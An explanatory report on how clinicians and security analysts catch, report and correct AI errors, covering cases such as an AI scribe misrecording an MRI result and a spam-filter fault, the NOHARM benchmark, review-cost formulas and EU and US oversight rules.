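# How people find, report and correct AI errors in healthcare and cybersecurity

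## What a correction loop is and where it is used

A correction loop is the process of detecting an AI error, correcting the output, reporting the error to people who can change the system, fixing the system, and later checking whether the fix worked. Hospitals need one because they use AI to read scans, score patients' risks, suggest treatment and draft notes. Organizations of every kind need one for computer security, where AI filters email, sorts warnings of possible attacks and sometimes blocks a suspected attacker before any person has looked. The usual safeguard against AI errors is a reviewer, the clinician or security analyst who checks an output before or after it takes effect. When a reviewer spots an error, the remaining steps of the loop still have to be done.

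### Two errors, from output to fix

Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog for the National Health Service (NHS), has highlighted a case in which an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and writes the note, got a woman's MRI result wrong. The summary recorded demyelination, serious nerve damage that can lead to multiple sclerosis, when it should have recorded "null demyelination". The woman, herself an NHS health professional, queried the entry, and the hospital corrected it. In a press account quoted in a forum thread on *Ambient AI in primary care*, she described "a very traumatising experience" and said she was told the diagnosis had been a typo.

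At 09:24 UTC on 25 April 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, began sending legitimate messages from Gmail accounts to users' junk folders. Microsoft opened an incident and explained that the messages resembled ones used in spam attacks. On 1 May, it reported that it had returned to the previous working version of the model, a step known as a rollback, according to the technology site Digitpatrox. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) describes messages going into quarantine as well.

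The hospital made a case correction, which fixed one AI output for one patient. Microsoft made a system correction, which means changing the model, rule, prompt or workflow so that the error does not recur. Neither correction replaces the other. Amending one patient's record does not stop the scribe from omitting the word "null" from another patient's scan result, and rolling back a spam model does not by itself retrieve an invoice that has spent six days in a junk folder.

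A system correction can also be too narrow. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* describes an earlier Exchange Online fault, from 22 to 24 April, in which a model treated legitimate Adobe emails as spam, again because they looked like spam. The Gmail fault began less than a day after that one ended. If both faults had the same cause, the first repair corrected the handling of Adobe's emails without fixing that cause.

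"Typo" was a poor answer to give the woman with the MRI result, because it suggests a human slip that doesn't matter to anyone else. She needed to hear that the tool had dropped a word, that her record was now correct, and whether anyone was checking other patients' notes for the same fault. A dismissive answer also gives people little reason to report the next error, and patients' reports are useful. AInauten's *Doctors' AI scribes get names of drugs and diagnoses wrong* says that patients have found mistakes in consultation transcripts that their GPs had missed.

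A feature Microsoft scheduled for mid-2025 uses a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text, to explain why its Defender security product classed a submitted email as spam, phishing or clean. The explanation does not tell the person who submitted the email whether anyone has repaired the filter. For clinical settings, *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients and clinicians should be able to request human reconsideration, learn the reasons for the result and obtain a correction or remedy. Little is known about how well such arrangements work. A scoping review of AI in nursing, *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, found no empirical evaluation of accountability or redress after an AI error in any of the reports it covered.

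### The tools and their reviewers

| Tool | What it produces | Who usually reviews it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A number or warning, for example that a patient may be developing sepsis | A doctor or nurse, before acting on it |
| Image reader | A finding on a scan | A radiologist, before the report becomes final; some tools pass on only the uncertain scans |
| LLM decision support | A suggested diagnosis or treatment, in words | The clinician, before deciding |
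| Note-writing tool | A draft note, letter or discharge summary | The clinician, before signing; sometimes the patient, much later |
| Email filter | A decision to deliver, junk or quarantine a message | Nobody beforehand; the recipient or an administrator afterwards |
| Alert-triage agent | A decision to close a security alert or pass it on | An analyst, for the alerts that the agent passes on; closed alerts only if someone samples them |
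| Automatic blocking | A locked account, an isolated laptop, a barred network address | An analyst afterwards, often because a user has complained |

These tools differ most in whether human review comes before or after the action. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* names the arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews the output and decides whether and how to use it. With a human on the loop, the tool acts first, and staff later review either a selection of its actions or the cases that meet a preset rule for uncertainty. In silent deployment, the hospital runs the tool and logs its outputs but does not use them in care, so that it can compare them with what happened to the patients.

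Clinics mostly put the human in the loop. US and EU authorities and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use (BMJ Future Health, 2026). The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a shift from decision-maker to AI reviewer, in which the clinician accepts, rejects or revises the tool's message or diagnosis instead of producing one from scratch. Rejecting or changing the tool's output is called an override.

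Some AI tools are checked much more than others before use. BMJ Future Health contrasts risk scores in emergency departments, which hospitals often build themselves and nobody regulates, with radiology AI, which regulators treat as medical device software. Generative AI in primary care is often a general-purpose product outside medical regulation, and one doctor may well use all three kinds of tool in a week.

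An AI system that reads medical images can be designed so that people review only some of its results. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* uses the example of a prostate MRI system that rules out cancer on some scans and sends uncertain ones to manual review. Users must also be able to override the system. If the image is poor or the output does not fit the scan, the user should escalate the case, which here means passing it to a radiologist for further examination, and write down why.

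AI note-writing tools usually require a clinician to sign a draft before it enters the patient's record. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes an application that used GPT-4o-mini to draft discharge summaries from the electronic patient record, for a clinician to edit and sign. The researchers tested it on 1,294 real hospital stays, half of them with an AI draft. Chelsea and Westminster Hospitals in London has used an AI discharge summary tool since August 2025, and a national rollout is planned. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reports that the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs want more evidence that the tool is safe before the rollout.

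A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks. Monitoring software raises alerts, and junior analysts do the alert triage, deciding whether to close each alert or pass it on. More senior analysts investigate the alerts that are passed on, and the most senior look for intruders that no alert has flagged. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of AI in this work. Some tools rank the alerts in the queue, some combine related alerts into an account of one attack, and some write summaries for the analyst. Others remove alerts before they reach the queue, so analysts are not in the loop for those alerts and cannot override a removal they never see. Only a small share of the studies come from working SOCs, so the survey is a better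 guide to what people have built than to how well it works in practice.

Email filters and automatic blocking put the human on the loop because nobody can read every message before delivery, and an attacker who has taken over an account can do harm in minutes. As a result, the first person to notice an error is often its victim, such as an employee who can no longer log in.

### Types of error

A false positive is an output that signals a disease or attack that is not there, and a false negative is one that misses a real disease or attack. The Gmail fault produced many false positives.

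Those terms suit tools that give a yes, a no or a score. Tools that write text can also fabricate, stating something that has no basis in the record or the conversation (researchers often call this a hallucination), or omit something that matters. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports a clear case of fabrication. Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health, produced a summary of a London patient's record that wrongly said he had diabetes and suspected heart disease, and included a fake hospital address. Because of the summary, he received an invitation to a diabetic screening.

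Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) points out that generated discharge documents can be readable and coherent but still leave out or invent clinical facts. Rewriting a note with AI can also improve its prose while losing medical detail. The categories also overlap. In the MRI case, the scribe omitted one word, which in effect gave the woman a false positive.

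### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Two rates describe how well a detection tool works. Sensitivity, which security papers call recall, is the share of real cases that the tool catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. A tool can do very well on both even when nearly everything it flags is harmless.

Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive and 10 of them are real attacks. The tool has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate.

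- Of the 10 real attacks, it flags 95%, or 9.5 on average.
- Of the 9,990 harmless alerts, it flags 5%, or about 500.
- So it flags about 509 alerts in all, and 9.5 of those are real: about one in 54.

In general, if $p$ is the share of alerts that are real attacks, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, then the share of flagged alerts that are real is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Perfect sensitivity would barely help, because even if the tool flagged all 10 attacks, only one flagged alert in 51 would be real. If the false-positive rate fell from 5% to 0.1%, about half the flagged alerts would be real. The arithmetic is the same for a scan reader that screens 10,000 people for a disease that 10 of them have.

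Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, a tenth of the share assumed in the example above. At that rate, the same tool would be right about one flagged alert in 527. Analysts who face this for months cope in ways such as suppressing whole classes of alert with blanket rules, or glancing at the severity score instead of investigating. Ndichu and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

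Missed attacks are rare but hard to find. At 95% sensitivity, the tool in the example misses one attack for every 20,000 alerts, and that attack is among roughly 19,000 unflagged alerts.

### What a reviewer needs

A person who is required to check every output may still be unable to do so. In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement amounts to meaningful oversight only if four conditions hold. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes these conditions in plain terms, and Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, gives the commentary's more formal names, shown here in brackets.

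- Knowledge of the system (epistemic capacity). A doctor who does not know that a scribe can drop a negative has no reason to look for one.
- Time to assess its outputs (cognitive space). At five minutes each, 509 flagged alerts would take one analyst more than 42 hours.
- Authority to challenge its recommendations (decisional authority). The woman with the MRI result could see the error, but only the hospital could change the record.
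- Practical ability to intervene (intervention effectiveness). An analyst may have permission to lift a wrongful block and still lack access to the console that does it.

Atiku and colleagues apply the same thinking to one reviewer and one task at a time. A nurse may have enough time and information to check a drafted appointment letter but far too little to check a discharge summary for a premature baby, which draws on knowledge spread across records, colleagues and parents. One serious gap can be enough to make the review fail. For example, links from each statement to its source don't help a reviewer who has no time to follow them. The evidence is thin. The study draws on 64 Reddit threads, and its findings about AI documentation rest mainly on four of them. The conditions are persuasive as a checklist that anyone can apply to a specific job before a tool goes live, but Atiku and colleagues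 present their own version as propositions to test.

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reaches a different conclusion from similar premises. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarizes his argument. He says that most clinicians lack the expertise or the time to evaluate medical AI, and that the poorest hospitals are the most rushed. In the short run, he would give clinicians narrow, clearly defined checking roles, with training and support. In the long run, he thinks regulators should approve tools that are safe with little oversight from individual clinicians, and experts should audit random samples of the tools' output.

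The disagreement is largely about whether hospitals will ever pay for the time that real review takes. Price has a point, since a condition that only rich hospitals can meet protects only their patients. But auditing a random sample is also a form of review, and the auditors would need the same four things.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, obliges providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to the task must be able to:

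- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The list covers three of the four conditions (knowledge, authority and the means to intervene) but not time. The compliance guidance for hospitals in *The EU AI Act* describes the duty as naming qualified staff for each high-risk system and giving them the authority and technical means to switch it off.

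The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from their general start date of 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I. The later date applies to medical devices that need outside certification. A note-writing tool is in that group only if it qualifies as such a device, and producing clinical text does not make it high-risk.

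Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit Article 14, among other articles, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It would be hard to argue that product law does so for human oversight of medical devices, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation does not specifically require it, as *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* notes.

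Most SOC tools will probably never come under Article 14. One way an AI system can count as high-risk is as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but Recital 55, *Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A security team that wants meaningful review of its triage agent will have to set its own standard.

Decision support software advises a clinician, who remains responsible for the decision. In the United States, such software is exempt from medical device regulation if it meets four criteria in federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it finalized in January. Under the fourth criterion, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily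 on it. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended use and required inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and show what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

In the American test, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, because the FDA considers the clinician unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against tools that miss the exemption only because they offer a single recommendation where just one is clinically appropriate. One example is a tool that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA still oversees, as devices, tools that use the same data to predict an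 event in the next 24 hours and any software that analyzes a medical image.

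## Estimating what errors cost

To decide how much checking to pay for, a hospital or security team has to estimate four costs: the harm AI errors do to patients and organizations, the time people waste following up false alarms, the staff time spent on review even when the output is right, and liability, the compensation someone may have to pay after a serious error. Researchers have measured parts of the harm and the wasted work, but estimates of review costs and liability still rest mostly on assumptions.

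### Harm to patients

NOHARM is a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, for measuring how much harm an AI system's medical advice could do. To create it, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2026) started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice about a patient. From these they built 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details that might identify anyone. They also made ten variants of each case by altering facts that should not affect the advice, to see whether the answers stayed the same. All the models they tested did worse on the variants.

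The team graded the answers against a list of sensible and harmful actions a doctor might take in each case. Eight LLMs proposed more than 17,000 actions, which the researchers condensed to 4,249, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians, from a panel of 29, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action a doctor should take (rated 7 or higher) is an error of omission, and recommending one a doctor should avoid (rated 3 or lower) is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three raters judged it severe. Another LLM then matched each answer to the rated actions, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

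The team's main results cover 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error, and the clinical tools did best. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. For comparison, the researchers also scored a doctor who does nothing. That was a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, so even the worst system's advice was better than no action.

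In one case, a doctor asked whether a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma could continue taking the cancer drug nivolumab after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answer the researchers use as their example of a weaker one, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

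Experts rated the harm that such advice could do, but no patient received it. A bad recommendation can injure someone only if a clinician acts on it and nobody corrects it in time. Even then, a mistake that would badly hurt some patients will not harm others. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their scores as rates of real clinical events.

The scoring is also strict. The grader often counted an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have arranged anyway. The cases are outpatient questions hard enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, so the rates could be quite different on a hospital ward or in a routine appointment.

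NOHARM is therefore good for comparing tools and for learning what kind of error to look for. To convert its rates into money, a hospital also needs to know how often a potentially severe error leads to an injury and what an injury costs. If, for illustration, one in 50 such errors injured a patient, the best system would cause about 0.6 injuries per 1,000 cases and the worst about 4.9. If one in 500 did, both numbers would be ten times smaller. A hospital that prices every potentially severe error as an injury will greatly overstate what it could save.

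### Harm to organizations

IBM's annual study of data breaches is the usual source for security costs. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the global average at $4.99 million per breach, 12% more than a year earlier and the highest on record. Healthcare had the most expensive breaches of any industry, at $6.64 million.

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, did the study, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analyzed it. According to IBM's press release (2026), the figure comes from 602 organizations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) adds that the data came from interviews and covered 16 countries and 17 industries.

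IBM's average breach cost includes detecting and escalating the breach, responding afterwards, notifying those affected, and lost business. In 2026, detection and escalation plus lost business made up 63% of the total, or about $3.1 million, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). In the previous year's study, detection and escalation averaged $1.47 million, lost business $1.38 million and the response $1.2 million, according to CyberScoop, which leaves a fairly small amount for notification. IBM's average already includes some investigation costs, so a team that adds its own investigators' hours to it may count them twice.

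The study covers AI mainly as the attacker's tool or target. One in four malicious breaches involved attackers who used AI, and these cost $6 million on average. More than a fifth of the organizations reported a breach aimed at their AI models or applications. None of these figures is specific to breaches that happened because a defender's AI closed an alert it should have passed on.

IBM also reports that organizations with extensive AI and automation in their security work had breach costs $1.93 million lower than those with none. The heavy users may also have had more money, better staff or simpler networks, which could explain some of the difference. Even if AI caused all of it, the figure would be a net benefit with the cost of the AI's mistakes already subtracted, so it would not show how large that cost was.

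The average cost of a breach is also the wrong estimate for the cost of a missed alert, because many missed attacks never become a breach of that size. If one in 100 leads to a $4.99 million breach, a missed attack costs $49,900 on average. If one in 10,000 does, it costs $499. Both rates are made up for illustration, and a security team would need to check what followed its own missed attacks to get a better one.

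### Work wasted on false alarms

People often quote alert figures from the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization that surveys SOCs every year. Its latest report, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), draws on 444 security staff and a separate group of 69 senior leaders, but doesn't give the number of alerts or the share that nobody investigates. The closest it comes is a question asking the leaders for the single biggest barrier to using their SOC fully. One possible answer was "too many alerts that we can't look into", but the most common, at 24%, was a lack of visibility across the organization. In announcing the survey, the SANS Institute (2026) described the staff's version of the same complaint as too many alerts that do not connect.

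SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a commercially sponsored paper, cites the 2025 SOC survey as finding that two-thirds of teams cannot keep up and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Neither figure appears in the published survey report, Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025). The figures may come from unpublished answers, but they are not a sound basis for a team's budget.

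Two other surveys give firmer but conflicting numbers. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports an average of 4,330 alerts a day, 63% of which staff don't investigate. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), which surveyed 250 security professionals, puts that share at 28%. Companies that sell AI for security operations paid for both surveys and had a reason to want large numbers. The two surveys may also have used different definitions of "investigate".

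The organizations in TechSpective's article had seven people handling alerts. If those seven investigated 37% of 4,330 alerts, each of them handled about 229 a day. In an eight-hour shift with no breaks and no other duties, that is roughly two minutes per alert. They must be only glancing at many of the alerts, or software must be doing a good part of the investigation.

Expert Insights also reports that 60% of those surveyed had seen an uninvestigated alert turn into a material incident. This figure doesn't show what share of uninvestigated alerts lead to incidents. Someone whose team ignores 300,000 alerts a year and suffers one incident as a result would be counted in the 60%.

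The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% the year before. When asked how often they encountered false positives, 42% chose "41% to 80%" and 20% chose "more than 80%". But only 43% of organizations tracked their false-positive rate as a performance measure, so many of these answers were probably estimates based on impressions.

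None of the alert surveys isolates the cost of AI errors, because they all combine alerts from machine-learning models with alerts from fixed rules. Leaving an alert uninvestigated is also not necessarily an error, since nearly all alerts are harmless.

A team can measure its own wasted work much more directly by counting one tool's false alarms and timing how long people spend on them. The example in the previous section produced about 500 false alarms from 10,000 alerts. At ten minutes each, those would take about 83 hours, which would cost €2,500 at an illustrative €30 an hour. Clinics have to count more than staff time, because a false alarm can also lead to needless screening invitations (like the London patient's), further tests, worry and a longer wait for someone else.

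### The cost of review

Review takes the same amount of time whether or not the output turns out to be wrong. The SANS Institute's paper gives the example of a mid-sized organization that receives 4,500 alerts a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 750 hours a day, or the full eight-hour shifts of nearly 94 analysts. The ten minutes is an assumption, and the actual time depends heavily on the task. Reading a two-line summary might take seconds, while checking a discharge summary against a long record could take much longer than ten minutes.

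Pay per minute is only a lower bound on this cost when a team is short of people. The security leaders in Crowley's 2026 survey named staff as the main limit on what they could fund, because of headcount caps, hiring freezes and competition for experienced analysts. If no more analysts are available, time spent checking AI outputs is taken from other investigations, and the team loses whatever those would have achieved. The same applies to a doctor with a full waiting room.

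Reviewers also do damage when they reject good outputs, and the second half of the NOHARM study gives some evidence of this. Wu and colleagues asked 101 practicing physicians to write management plans for six cases each. The physicians could use only conventional resources for two cases, chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and use anything they liked for two. Physicians with access to AI wrote better plans, but they often left out the model's appropriate recommendations. If they had adopted every recommendation the model gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model's own.

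This does not measure how often physicians wrongly overrode the model. They exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, and some may have overlooked a suggestion or thought it too obvious to write down. Still, an estimate that assumes reviewers never reject correct outputs leaves out a real harm.

### Liability

Liability partly concerns who pays for harm that has already happened. Compensation transfers money from a hospital to an injured patient, so adding it to the cost of the injury counts the same loss twice. Legal fees and staff time spent on the claim are extra costs. For the hospital, the compensation is also a cost, and an injury for which nobody claims compensation may cost it very little.

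On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, published a framework on who should be responsible when clinical AI fails. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, says it covers decisions, actions and failures that involve AI in care. The framework gives separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the healthcare organizations that deploy the tools. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's view that doctors should not have to be patients' safeguard against a faulty tool when other people control much of how it is built and deployed.

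The AMA's argument is a good one, even though it represents physicians and so has an obvious interest in sharing the burden. A developer has the most influence over how often a tool is wrong. A hospital decides which tool to buy, how many outputs each clinician must check and how long they get to do it. The clinician mostly controls how carefully to look in the time available. Yet Wu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. This gives developers and hospitals little financial reason to make errors rarer or easier to see.

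The framework is a professional body's position and does not bind courts. It gives no figures for how often AI errors lead to claims or how much those claims cost. In vignette experiments, people read an invented case of a missed diagnosis and decide whom to blame. These experiments can test, for example, whether people blame a doctor more for ignoring a correct AI warning than for missing the disease unaided. The results would help predict how defensively doctors will behave, but not how much a hospital should budget for claims.

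### When review pays

A simple rule brings these costs together. It needs six quantities for a given type of output:

- $p$, the share of outputs that are wrong;
- $d$, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches;
- $C$, the average cost of an error that gets through, including any liability;
- $r$, the cost of one review;
- $f$, the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns;
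- $W$, the cost of wrongly overturning one.

Without review, errors cost $pC$ per output on average. With review, each output costs $r$ to check. The reviewer misses a share $1-d$ of the errors, which still cost $p(1-d)C$, and overturns some right outputs, which costs $(1-p)fW$. Review pays when the total with review is lower than the total without it:

$$r + p(1-d)C + (1-p)fW < pC$$

Subtracting $p(1-d)C$ from both sides gives

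$$p \cdot d \cdot C > r + (1-p) \cdot f \cdot W$$

The left side is the harm that review prevents. The right side is what review costs, including the damage it does.

For example, a record review in Kenya, described in a later section, gives $p = 0.078$ and $d = 0.42$. The other values are illustrative: $r$ = €5 (ten minutes at €30 an hour), $f = 0.02$ and $W$ = €100. The right side is then 5 + 0.922 × 0.02 × 100, or about €6.84. The left side is 0.078 × 0.42 × $C$, or 0.03276$C$. Dividing 6.84 by 0.03276 shows that review is worthwhile if an average error costs more than about €210. With these values, it would be worth checking for wrong drug doses but not for clumsy wording.

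The threshold rises quickly as reviewers catch fewer errors. If $d$ halves, the threshold doubles.

| Share of errors caught ($d$) | Review pays if an error costs more than about |
|---|---|
| 100% | €88 |
| 42% | €210 |
| 21% | €420 |
| 10% | €880 |
| 5% | €1,750 |
| 0% | Never pays |

The top row shows that if an error costs less than €88, even a perfect reviewer costs more than they save at these prices. The lower rows show the risk of relying on tired or hurried reviewers. An organization that shortens each check lowers $r$, but it can easily lose more from the drop in $d$. If halving the time lowers $r$ to €2.50 but reviewers then catch 10% of errors instead of 42%, the threshold rises from €210 to about €560.

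The rule uses the average cost of an error, which is risky if reviewers mostly catch the cheap ones. Imagine 100 errors, of which 90 cost €100 each and ten cost €5,000 each, so that the average is €590. At the rates above, finding 42 of them means reviewing about 1,280 outputs, at a total cost of nearly €8,800. If the 42 are a random selection, review prevents about €24,800 of harm, far more than it costs. If all 42 are cheap errors, it prevents only €4,200 and loses money. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, which are hard to see, so reviewers may miss the errors that cost the most. A team should therefore estimate $d$ separately for its most serious errors where it can.

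The rule assumes that catching an error avoids its whole cost, which is roughly true when a person checks before the error has any effect. In the Gmail fault, though, someone could have found a legitimate email in a junk folder days later and recovered only part of its value. For late corrections like this, $C$ on the left side should be only the part of the cost that can still be avoided.

Who bears the cost can change the decision to review, even when the total stays the same. If a hospital pays for all the review but bears only a quarter of the cost of an error, with patients and insurers bearing the rest, review saves the hospital money only when an error costs more than about €840 in total. Between €210 and €840, review is worthwhile overall but loses the hospital money. Liability rules that make the hospital or the developer bear more of the cost narrow that range.

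Catching an error is worth more when it leads to a correction of the system than when the reviewer corrects only the case at hand. If each caught error leads to a system correction that prevents, on average, one more error of the same kind, the benefit doubles and the threshold falls to about €105, before counting the cost of reporting and repair.

Checking for errors is hardest to justify when they are rare. In the earlier SOC example, one real attack was hidden among roughly 19,000 alerts that the tool had not flagged. Suppose an analyst reviews all of them at €5 each and has a 42% chance of recognizing the attack. Even if the analyst never raises a false alarm, the review is worth its cost only if a missed attack would cost more than about €226,000. If the team can pick out a group of unflagged alerts in which attacks are ten times as common, that figure drops to about €23,000 for reviewing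 the group.

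## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

A hospital or security team that cannot check every AI output properly has to decide how to use its reviewers' time. Reviewers can check everything before it takes effect, check only the uncertain or high-stakes outputs, or check a sample after the AI has acted. A team can also let the AI act alone, but only where someone can undo the action. Most organizations will need a mixture, because a chemotherapy dose needs more careful review than a newsletter sent to the junk folder.

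### What speaks for each option

Reviewing every output before it is used gives a person the chance to stop any error before it does harm. This suits outputs that are few, serious and hard to reverse, such as a change to a cancer patient's treatment. It works less well when there are many outputs, because rushed reviewers catch fewer errors.

Checking only uncertain or high-stakes outputs leaves more time for each one. Selecting outputs by uncertainty relies on the AI to identify its own doubtful cases, so reviewers can miss errors it makes with high confidence. Selecting by stakes depends on the action instead, so a hospital can send every chemotherapy dose to a pharmacist however confident the AI is.

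Reviewing a sample of outputs after they have been acted on suits large volumes of low-stakes decisions, and decisions that cannot wait for a person. A random sample includes outputs that nobody had reason to doubt, so it can reveal errors the AI made with high confidence. It does not help the people affected by errors outside the sample, and finding rare errors requires a large sample.

Limiting the AI to actions that people can undo lets it respond quickly while limiting the harm from its mistakes. For example, an email filter might quarantine a message but never delete it. This works only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and even then some harm remains. Disconnecting a computer on a hospital ward can interrupt care even if staff reconnect it within minutes. Closing a security alert is easy to undo, but analysts don't reopen an alert unless they have a reason to look at it again.

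A security operations center (SOC) can give the same AI tool more autonomy on some tasks than on others. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, from manual work to full automation. A SOC would choose the level for each task based on how complex and critical the task is and how far staff can trust the AI with it. The paper illustrates the framework with an LLM assistant in a simulated SOC. The framework is a reasonable way to organize the decision, but it doesn't show which level catches the most errors.

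### Setting a threshold

"Uncertain" has to become a number before software can sort outputs by it. The cost rule from the previous section supplies one if a team applies it to a single output. Let $q$ be the chance that this output is wrong, with $r$, $d$ and $C$ as before. Leaving aside right outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn, review is worthwhile when

$$q > \frac{r}{dC}$$

Suppose a review costs €5 and the reviewer catches 90% of errors. If an error costs €50, a review is worth its cost only when the chance of an error is above about 11%, so an output with a 5% chance of being wrong can go through unchecked. If an error costs €500, the threshold is 1.1% and the same output needs review. At €50,000, the threshold is about one in 9,000, which in practice means checking nearly everything.

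The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of $q$. Many tools report a confidence score, but a score of 95% is useful here only if outputs with that score are right about 95% of the time. A team should compare past scores with how often the outputs were right before using the scores to decide who reviews which outputs.

Attack detectors need a threshold too, for raising an alert in the first place. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, use a standard result from detection theory. The detector should flag an event if the evidence is at least $\eta$ times as likely to come from an attack as from harmless activity, where

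$$\eta = \frac{c_{FP}\,(1-p)}{c_{FN}\,p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of events that are attacks, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed attack. Suppose a missed attack costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. If 2% of events are attacks, $\eta$ is 0.49, and the detector should flag even some events that look more like harmless activity than like an attack. If only 0.01% are attacks, $\eta$ is about 100, and the detector should require far stronger evidence before flagging an event. A team that tunes its detector on test data with many attacks will therefore get far too many false alarms on a network where attacks are rare.

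### How more review can lower detection

In the same paper, Aljumaily and colleagues simulate a SOC with a limited number of analysts. The simulation has three steps:

1. Three detectors watch the network, the computers and the industrial equipment. Each one wrongly flags 5% of harmless events, and an alert goes out if any of them flags something. Together they flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events.
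2. Analysts review a share $v$ of the alerts, picked at random. They confirm 90% of the real attacks they see and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless events.
3. The system automatically acts on every alert that nobody reviews, as if it were a real attack.

The SOC then acts on a share $0.984\,[0.9v + (1-v)]$ of attacks and a share $0.143\,[0.05v + (1-v)]$ of harmless events.

| Share of alerts that analysts review | Share of attacks acted on | Share of harmless events acted on |
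|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

More review lowers detection because analysts have a one in ten chance of dismissing each real attack they review, whereas the automatic response never dismisses one.

The simulation assumes that 2% of events are attacks, so 10,000 events include 200. Going from 12% to full review reduces the number of attacks that the SOC acts on from about 194 to 177. It also reduces wrongful actions against harmless activity from about 1,235 to 69. Before counting the analysts' time, full review is better unless a missed attack does more than about 68 times as much harm as a wrongful action. A missed attack may well be that much worse in an office where the wrongful action locks an account, but it may not be in a factory where the wrongful action stops a production line.

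Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all, but their equations for the two shares don't support this. Both shares change linearly with $v$, so if costs are fixed, the cheapest choice is always to review either everything or nothing.

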